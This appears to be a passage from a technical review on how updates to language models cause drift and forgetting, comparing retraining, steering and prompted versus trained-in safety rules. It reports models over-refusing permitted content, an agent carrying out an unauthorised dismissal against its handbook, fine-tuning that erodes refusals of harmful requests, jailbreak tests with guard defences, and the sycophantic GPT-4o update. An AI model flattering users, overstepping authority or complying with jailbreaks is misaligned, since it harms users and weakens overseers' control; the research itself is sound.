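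## Drift from the base model and loss of earlier objectives

Even with a correct reward model, an update can damage behaviour the developer wanted to keep. A model trained on a new safety rule may get worse at mathematics, and one trained to be more helpful may stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers usually try to explain this forgetting by drift, the distance the model has moved from its starting point.

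Weight drift is a change in the model's parameters, and output drift is a change in the probabilities of its answers, as measured by KL divergence. Steering causes only output drift. Retraining causes both, though not in proportion, because the answers can be much more sensitive to some weights than to others.

### How far best-of-N moves the answers

The usual formula for best-of-N's KL divergence from the base model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

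*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the distance, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a prompt has two equally probable answers, one good and one bad. When N is large, best-of-N almost always gives the good answer, but the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the three-answer example with the old reward, best-of-4 moves the model 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula overstates the distance by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most probable answer. For long answers, δ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact. If the base model nearly always gives the same short refusal, the true distance can be much smaller than the formula gives.

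The bound holds for every prompt, including prompts the developer never tested, and no ordinary training method comes with such a guarantee. But the bound does not measure quality, because it depends only on N and is the same whether the scorer picks the best draft or the worst.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model gives little weight to answers that have almost disappeared, because it averages over the answers that best-of-N returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the base model's answers, by N − 1 − ln N. This bound is 1.6 nats for 4 drafts, 12.2 for 16 and 58.8 for 64. These values are much larger than those in the first direction because best-of-16, for example, makes a median-scoring answer about 2,000 times less probable.

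Best-of-N can lose an earlier objective without any change to the weights. Suppose that 1% of the base model's answers to a certain kind of prompt break an old safety rule, and that a new helpfulness scorer ranks those answers above all others. Best-of-16 will then break the rule about 15% of the time on those prompts. The developer can prevent this by keeping the old objective in the score.

### Forgetting after imitation and after reinforcement learning

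In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from another source. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, and in the robot-control models on opening and closing drawers.

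Reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics.

To find the cause of forgetting, the researchers built a test small enough to repeat many times. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many distributions of labels were equally good, much as many texts can answer one prompt. They plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, and the results from both training methods fell on one curve. That curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight drift explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71%.

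Reinforcement learning drifts less because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose B and C are both correct in the three-answer example and A is wrong. Removing A and keeping the others in proportion gives B 0.75 and C 0.25, which is 0.92 nats from the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer C pushes the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away that is no more correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward ends at the correct distribution closest to the base model. Reinforcement learning itself isn't essential, since supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting in the small test.

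In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same contrast with larger models. They trained each model on one task and then tested it on the others, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
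|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

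Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. The important factor was that the model kept learning from its own current answers.

In the same study, models trained on their own correct answers, sampled once before training began, also forgot a great deal. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly avoided the problem. A developer that steers first and then distils from a single stored batch of best-of-N drafts is doing something very similar to sampling once. Repeated distillation with fresh drafts, as in BOND, looks safer for the model's other abilities, but it increases the risk of over-optimisation.

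### Which prompts the drift is measured on

Later evidence suggests that KL divergence on the new task does not predict forgetting reliably enough for a developer to use it alone to decide when to stop training.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the divergence and the loss on other tasks. Reinforcement learning tended to produce less of both than supervised fine-tuning, but a larger divergence did not always mean a larger loss. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a divergence of 71 and no loss on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instructions, the same model had a divergence of 61 and lost 26 points. A small Qwen model lost 14 points at a divergence of only 3. Each divergence was estimated from 100 examples, which adds noise, but differences this large suggest that no single value is safe for every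 task.

Two other papers also found exceptions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), training runs with more divergence showed more forgetting on one dataset but often less on another, though each comparison included only six runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested a method that trains by trying random changes to the weights. This method moved the weights several orders of magnitude further than reinforcement learning did, and the model forgot more. With reinforcement learning, however, divergence had no clear relation to performance on the earlier task.

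Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the new task is the wrong place to measure. For a score between 0 and 1, they prove that the average on an old task can change by at most

√(K/2),

where K is the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old task's prompts. If K is 0.02 nats, the score can move by at most 0.1. Above 2 nats the bound says nothing. *TMS* (2026) proves a version that is twice as loose. Neither bound works with a divergence measured on the new task, unless the two tasks resemble each other.

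In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, was trained on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. With GSPO, a form of reinforcement learning, accuracy averaged 70.1% when each task was tested right after training on it, but 55.9% across all five at the end. The model also lost 8.6 points on a set of general benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, and the model lost 14.6 points on the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the model still forgot a good deal after training on five unfamiliar tasks in a row.

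A KL penalty measured on the current task didn't reliably help. With GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, it raised this model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it also slowed learning, and the gain was not consistent across model sizes.

The paper's remedy limits drift in only some weights. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further movement in them during later tasks. This raised final accuracy to 67.3%, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, hardly better than no protection. Total weight drift may predict forgetting so poorly because the damage depends on which weights move.

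### Two sets of preferences in sequence

Most of these experiments added a skill with right and wrong answers. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, from June 2026, is closer to a change of objective. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one set of preferences and then on another, for four pairs of objectives in both orders. They trained only a LoRA adapter about 1% of the model's size, and the second stage continued from the first stage's adapter.

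The main measure was the margin, which is 0.3 times the increase over the base model in the log-odds of the preferred answer versus the rejected one, so the base model's margin is zero. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons with a positive margin, and 50% is neutral. The second-to-last column below comes from the opposite order, in which the base model had trained only on the other objective.

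| Data and order of training | Margin on first objective, after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change | Change from training the base model on the second objective alone | Accuracy on first objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.50 | −0.51 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.22 | −0.36 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
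| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | −0.27 | −0.36 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | −0.21 | −0.01 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | +2.86 | +1.32 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | +0.61 | +0.76 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | +6.92 | +6.15 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
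| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.33 | 13.11 | +7.78 | +7.47 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 69%. In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin kept growing while the model trained on helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty both improved in either order, which isn't surprising, because training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

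In all eight cases, the change in the margin has the same sign as the second objective's effect on the untrained base model, and usually a similar size. This is expected under the tilted distribution, because tilting twice adds the two rewards. The second reward therefore shifts the log-odds of each comparison by the same amount whether or not the first stage took place. On this view, much of what looks like forgetting is the new objective's ordinary effect on comparisons that the old one also covers. A developer could estimate this effect in advance by briefly training a copy of the base model on the new objective and testing it on the old comparisons. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from eight runs of one model.

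However, a higher average margin can hide losses on individual comparisons. When a model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, its average helpfulness margin doubled but its accuracy fell by ten points, so large gains on some comparisons outweighed losses on others. On HH-RLHF, only 39% of the helpfulness comparisons improved after harmlessness training, as measured with a correction for length. The largest losses were among the comparisons on which the model had been most confident.

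The researchers scored stored answers instead of having the models write new ones, so it's unclear how much users would notice. They also did not test reversed preferences. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both sets, and the researchers found no pair whose preference had flipped.

### What the gradients leave unexplained

The losses may occur because training on the two objectives moves the weights in opposite directions. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest. If the cosine between the two gradients is −1, each step towards one objective undoes progress on the other. If the cosine is 0, the gradients are perpendicular, and a very small step towards one objective leaves the other unchanged.

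The average cosine between the gradients ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across all eight runs, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes that direct opposition is probably not the main cause. It suggests drift, objectives of unequal strength or the absence of the earlier data instead, but does not test these explanations against each other. The cosines also don't separate the runs that lost from those that gained. One run with a cosine of −0.002 lost part of its first objective, while another at −0.001 more than doubled its margin.

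This is weak evidence against a direct conflict. Each measurement used a small batch of examples, and the noise in a batch pulls the cosine towards zero. With 84 million adjustable parameters, nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular anyway. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in a different experiment, and found a clearer signal only when they restricted the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most.

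A second check again found a right angle, this time between the adapter's movement in stage 2 and its position after stage 1. Almost any update would have given this result, because the check mostly compared the update with random numbers. Half of a LoRA adapter's matrices start with random values. For an adapter of this shape, the standard random values have a total length of about 48.9, and the adapters still measured between 48.8 and 49.4 after stage 1.

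### Safety lost to harmless data

Developers often continue training a model on material unrelated to safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that this typically makes the model comply with far more harmful requests, and that as few as 100 harmless examples can produce the full effect. Researchers disagree about why, and the proposed causes include a few unusual examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the loss around the aligned weights. The paper argues that training disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals, which would also explain why safety is often easy to restore.

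Bach and colleagues measured the loss of earlier objectives over four rounds of supervised fine-tuning: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before training, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models complied with 2% to 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. The table gives the average compliance rate over the four rounds.

| Model | Ordinary training | With a KL penalty towards the aligned model | Without high-gradient examples |
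|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 43.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 17.8% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty barely helped. The argument by Luo and colleagues would explain this if the program computed the penalty on the training examples, as is usual. By that argument, a model can stay close to its old answers on medical questions and still change its answers to requests for a weapon.

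Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients worked much better. These were mostly questions with very short expected answers, where the model would normally have written at length. Training on them moved the Qwen2.5 model to a KL divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned version. With moderate-gradient examples, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. The high-gradient examples therefore moved the model back towards its state before alignment, so the direction of drift matters as well as the distance. Selecting examples this way adds 51% to the computation, and even the best results are well above the starting rates.

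General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. On four tests of reasoning and common sense, the ordinary and selectively trained versions of each model differed by less than two points, while their compliance with harmful requests differed by up to 26 points.

### Ability lost to alignment

Alignment training can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two models on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The average score across general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.9 to 71.4, and by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

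Much of this loss came with little gain in preference accuracy. Training Llama on a random 5% of the comparisons lowered its score on the general tests by only 1.1 points and still raised accuracy on held-out preferences by 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the full set. A carefully chosen 5% lowered the general score by 0.9 points and raised preference accuracy by 10.8. The selection favours comparisons in which the base model does not strongly favour either answer, the two answers are similar in length, and the vocabulary differs from that of the general tests. For Llama, then, using less data accounts for nearly all of the reduction in loss, and careful selection mainly improves accuracy on held-out preferences.

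Keeping the model closer to the base model generally preserved more of its abilities but aligned it less well. A developer that has to update its model every few weeks could therefore start with a small, well-chosen set of comparisons and add more only if the new behaviour is too weak.

### Continuing or starting again

CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign all start a second or third update from the latest model, but restarting from the original model was more robust in the repeated RLHF experiments.

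Another disadvantage of continuing is that the model can drift far from the original, because the KL penalty usually refers to the model at the start of the current round. Wolf and colleagues set it this way when a round began from a mixture of earlier weights, and the sequential DPO runs did the same with the previous adapter. The penalty then limits the change in each round but not the total. For a weak tilt, the KL divergence is about β²/2 times the variance of the reward, so four rounds of 0.1 nats each add up to about 0.4 nats if the four rewards are uncorrelated, and to about 1.6 if they are perfectly correlated. A developer that continues should also measure the distance from the original model.

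Restarting from the base model limits how far the updated model drifts from it, but requires a full retraining. Steering in effect restarts from the base model with every answer, but it keeps any objectives that earlier training built into that model, including ones the developer now wants to drop.

In that case, the update is meant to cause drift. Suppose the latest model matches the old target in the three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The new target is 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09, which is 0.27 nats away. A developer that allowed only 0.1 nats of movement from the latest model would keep part of the outdated preference for C. The theory of why reinforcement learning forgets less has the same limit. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning preserves an old behaviour when the target distribution still includes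 that behaviour. Preserving it is a failure if the update is supposed to remove it.

A single figure for drift mixes these cases, but a developer can separate them by measuring drift on three sets of prompts. On prompts that the new objective covers, the answers should change, and people should check that they changed in the right direction. On prompts for earlier objectives still in force, such as refusals, even a small divergence is a reason to compare the answers one by one. Unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming need their own tests, because the refusal results show that one kind of behaviour can collapse while the others barely change.

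## Written rules in the prompt compared with trained-in rules

Many changes to a model's objectives come as text, such as new guidance from a regulator or a company's revised safety rules. A developer can put the text in the system prompt or train the model to follow it. Changing the prompt is quicker, but a trained model does not need the text in its prompt.

### Teaching a model to follow changeable rules

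Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, combined the two approaches. They trained a model once to obey safety settings written in plain language, then changed its behaviour by editing those settings in the system prompt. One setting, for a games company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

For training, they sorted risky content into eight categories. A setting can permit any combination of these, which gives 256 possibilities. They wrote out each one using ten templates, for a total of 2,560 written settings. They then paired each request with settings that permitted its content and settings that didn't. Each answer received a small penalty for every permitted risk it contained, a larger one for not addressing the request, and the largest for every forbidden risk. They used these penalties to create 122,000 comparisons between answers for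 supervised training and DPO.

They scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, made the score negative if the answer broke the setting, and gave refusals zero. With the setting in the prompt but no special training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.18, mostly because it kept refusing content that the setting allowed. Training raised the average to 0.41. For settings involving kinds of content left out of training, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.29. However, the share of helpful answers that broke the setting also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%. The score lets one good answer cancel out one harmful one, which would be unsuitable for dangerous content.

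Later work has added reasoning about the rules. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) has the model work through a hierarchy of risk categories, each with its own kind of response. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) has models deliberate over written specifications while answering. It reports that recent frontier models still fall short, especially when an answer must satisfy both safety rules and other behavioural rules.

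In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) instead give the changeable rule to the reward model, which takes it as input along with the conversation and scores the answer. A developer may therefore not have to train a new reward model for every new rule. Part of the training used stricter and looser wordings of the same rule. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On requests from the 2024 project, their model's F1 was 94.6%, compared with 81.4% for the Llama model they started from and 85.9% for OpenAI's open classifier, which also takes a written rule as input. On a second test with unfamiliar and often longer rules, its lead over the Llama model was smaller, with an F1 of 75.8% compared with 73.4%.

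### Training a rule in from its text

PolicyAlign needs only the text of a rule, with no human examples or comparisons. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, describe three steps:

1. Give the rule to a strong model, such as GPT-5.4, and have it write requests that would violate the rule, varying the topic, severity and wording.
2. For each request, generate one answer with the rule in the prompt and one without it. Keep the requests for which the rule changes the answer most.
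3. Have the model answer those requests without the rule, and train it to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that can see the rule.

The second step scores both answers under the model without the rule. Suppose that model gives its own answer an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and the rule-guided answer −1.5. The difference of 1.2 is large, so training has a lot to change. If the model already refuses the request, the two answers are similar and the difference is close to zero.

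The third step is self-distillation, because the teacher is a copy of the student. At each token, training reduces

KL( q(next token | request) ‖ p(next token | rule, request) ),

where q is the model in training, p is the copy, and both also see the answer so far. This is called the reverse KL divergence because the student comes first. It heavily penalises a student for tokens that the teacher almost never gives. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the student gives each 50%. The reverse divergence is 1.27 nats, compared with 0.60 in the other direction. A student that always said "Sorry" would have a reverse divergence of only 0.02, so the method does little to preserve the teacher's rarer answers.

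A rule in the prompt doesn't come with a reward, but the model's probabilities with and without the rule define one: log p(y|rule, x) − log p(y|x). Tilting the base model by this reward at β = 1 gives the prompted model, so distilling the rule has the same target as RLHF with this reward and the same β. In PolicyAlign, the target also moves slowly, because the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

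Wu and colleagues based their general safety rule on a risk-management document from NIST, the US standards agency. Training ran for 50 steps, which took about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and 16 for one with 14 billion. The table gives percentages. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its figure is the share the model fully answered. General ability is the average score on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

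| Model and method | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, Fortress | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no rule | 62.3 | 61.0 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Rule in the prompt | 33.3 | 43.2 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Supervised training on safe answers | 13.7 | 17.8 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 12.4 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no rule | 47.8 | 46.4 | 96.4 | 51.8 |
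| Rule in the prompt | 12.6 | 16.6 | 82.4 | 50.3 |
| Supervised training on safe answers | 4.6 | 7.6 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| PolicyAlign | 4.8 | 7.2 | 90.4 | 52.1 |

On WildJailbreak, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers was 21 percentage points lower with the rule trained in than with the rule in the prompt. The gap was only 8 points for the larger model, which followed the prompt much better. With both models, though, training left a little over a third as many unsafe answers as prompting did. Training's advantage over prompting matters mainly for hostile prompts, since either method kept unsafe answers below 1% when harmful requests were undisguised.

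The choice of training requests explains much of why a distilled model can be safer than a model with the rule in its prompt. When Wu and colleagues chose requests for the 7-billion-parameter model at random, 25.9% of its WildJailbreak answers were unsafe, about twice as many as with the filter. The moving teacher may also have helped. Another possible reason is that a hostile prompt can draw the model's attention away from a rule in its context but not from one in its weights.

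Four other training methods left 13% to 14% of the smaller model's WildJailbreak answers unsafe, so they achieved nearly all of the safety gain without PolicyAlign. PolicyAlign's advantage is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and, compared with supervised training, loses much less general ability. All these tests used single requests from fixed collections, so an attacker who could study the trained model and try repeatedly would probably do better.

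PolicyAlign builds on a method from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which found a similar advantage outside safety. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without a special prompt, 66.4% with one and 76.3% after the prompt was distilled into its weights. But the distilled model had also practised on thousands of similar questions, so the gain does not come only from moving the prompt's content into the weights.

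### Refusing more and judging better

A rule can reduce unsafe answers by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, or by helping it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts mainly increase refusals overall.

The PolicyAlign results fit this finding. One can compare them using d′, a measure from signal-detection theory. Here, d′ is the share of harmful requests handled safely minus the share of harmless requests not fully answered, after converting both shares to standard normal units. If a model only becomes more cautious, both shares rise and d′ stays about the same.

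For Qwen2.5-7B, using WildJailbreak and XSTest, d′ is 1.3 without the rule, 1.5 with it in the prompt and 2.4 after PolicyAlign. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the prompt lowered d′ from 1.7 to 1.2, and the model fully answered only 68.8% of the harmless requests. Training raised d′ to 2.5. (The harmful and harmless requests come from different tests, so these values are useful only for comparing versions of the same model.)

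### Adding a warning to the prompt

A developer without access to the weights can have a second model inspect each request. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, tested two versions of a guard that either blocks a request or adds a short risk report before passing it on. The simpler version reads the request once and writes about 28 tokens. The more thorough version is an agent that checks the request with several tools, and its reports average 186 or 303 tokens, depending on the model it uses.

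The simple guard and the stronger agent both generally reduced successful attacks, but by very different amounts. When attackers disguised a harmful request so that the model had to reconstruct it, Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, failed to refuse 98% of the time without a guard, 67% with the simple guard and 1% with the stronger agent. When the attack unfolded as a story over several turns, the rates were 100% without a guard, 69% with the simple guard and 54% with the agent. When the model still answered despite these defenses, its answers were usually less harmful.

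Xu and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal or safety warning as a successful attack, so their success rates can include harmless answers. One kind of attack succeeded against Qwen3-Thinking 82% of the time by this measure, yet the model's answers had an average harm score of 1.00, the lowest possible. The simple guard reduced the success rate to 20%, but this may largely mean that the model refused more requests it had already been answering safely. They tested only attacks, so any drawbacks for ordinary users are unknown. Their totals also combine blocked requests with requests that went ahead with a report, so they don't isolate the effect of the added text.

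### Long and conflicting rules

Prompts become less reliable as rules accumulate. If a model follows each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all the rules in a 10-rule prompt 74% of the time, but in an 80-rule prompt only 9% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules, and the share of essays that satisfied every rule reached its lowest level by 80 rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) found that a rule's position also matters. Models followed the first rules in a list almost perfectly, but losses grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time the position number doubled, so a new rule added at the end of the list goes where models are least likely to follow it.

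Prompted rules also work less well when they are vague. A deployed agent that helped people reflect on their experiences averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when its prompt said "avoid long responses", and 2.3 when the prompt later set a limit of two. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that rules about the agent's disposition worked only partly, and that an instruction to challenge participants had no effect. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) concludes that regulators can control a prompt's text without controlling the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

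The problem is more serious for agents. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The agents had to find the handbook among their files and follow it while using email, calendars and other tools. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Tasks had about 13 requirements on average, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would score about the same. Allowing one missed requirement per trial roughly doubled the leading models' scores.

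Many failures involved a request that conflicted with the handbook. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one, it did so after searching for the required authorisation and finding none. Panavas and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing critical rules with ordinary software that can block an action.

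OpenAI's Model Spec gives each section one of five levels of authority. When sections conflict, the one at the higher level takes precedence (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026). This resolves some conflicts in principle, but models don't apply the rules consistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge was inconsistent at least 20% of the time, even when only the highest level counted.

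Training does not avoid these problems if the teacher gets the rules from a prompt. PolicyAlign would train the student to copy how the teacher handled a long or contradictory document, including its mistakes. Wu and colleagues assume the rule is clear and suggest that developers may first have to break up and interpret a longer one. A developer could, for example, distil a few rules at a time and check the teacher's answers to each group before training.

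After training, the model no longer has to process a long rules document with every request. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that training an agent's rules into the model cut input tokens by up to 97.3%.

### Revising a rule after training

A trained-in rule is harder to revise than one written in the prompt. The same work on policy documents gave trained agents new rules in the prompt and found that replacing the whole set was harder than overriding part of it. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) also tested trained models with changed rules in the prompt, and models trained with its method handled the changes better than those trained with the alternatives. So a developer may be able to use a prompt to override a trained-in rule for a while, but replacing the full set of rules is a good reason to train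 again from the original model.

Leaving the old prompt in place after distilling it into a model can also reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models and then put the same prompts back. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the models often got questions wrong with the prompt that they had got right without it. Ordinary distillation trains only the answers given without the prompt, so nothing keeps the prompted answers correct. Their remedy penalizes differences between the answers given with and without the prompt. On average, it lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was restored by 7.2 percentage points. A developer that uses ordinary distillation should test the model both with and without the old prompt before release.

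Deleting a rule may not be enough to make a model stop applying it. Jiang and colleagues tested their reward model on answers that broke exactly one rule. With the rule in the prompt, the model marked 84% of these answers unsafe. It still marked about 72% unsafe when they deleted the rule, but only about 14% when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. Earlier safety training had probably taught the model to object to such content even without the rule. A developer that wants to relax a standard should therefore state what is now allowed.

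### Who can remove the rule

On a hosted service, users cannot delete the system prompt or switch off a guard. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without either, so only trained-in rules still apply.

Zhang and colleagues say that the provider of a model trained to obey changeable settings should never give end users direct access to it. In their design, authorised customers propose a setting, the provider reviews and edits it, and users get only the model with that setting fixed. If the weights became public, anyone could bypass this review and write a permissive setting.

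Fine-tuning can weaken a trained-in rule, sometimes even when the new training data are harmless. It can also make a model more likely to break rules in its prompt. When GPT-4o had a safety setting in its prompt, 0.8% of its answers were helpful but broke the setting. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to refuse less, the rate rose to 24.1% with the same kind of settings in the prompt. Its score on a general conversation test hardly changed, from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10, so a routine check of ability would not have revealed the damage.

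The researchers altered GPT-4o, whose weights were not public, through fine-tuning that OpenAI offered to customers. A provider that sells fine-tuning should therefore test each customer's version for safety as well as ability. It can also keep a separate guard in front of the model, because fine-tuning does not change the guard. A developer that releases a model's weights has neither safeguard, and a determined user can weaken the trained-in rule.

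## How changes to deployed systems have gone

Most of the evidence on steering and retraining comes from experiments with small models. For chatbots with millions of users, outsiders depend largely on what developers publish after something goes wrong. One of the fullest accounts is about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new alignment training. Its staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

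The April update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering one. The frank answer still scores higher after any two changes, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes it more probable.

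Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it.

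The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to get users' approval would do well on the test.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm quickly, though it gives no figures. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

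Rolling back the update required no training, since OpenAI still had the old weights. But a rollback reverses the whole update, so users presumably also lost any improvements to memory and any fresher data.

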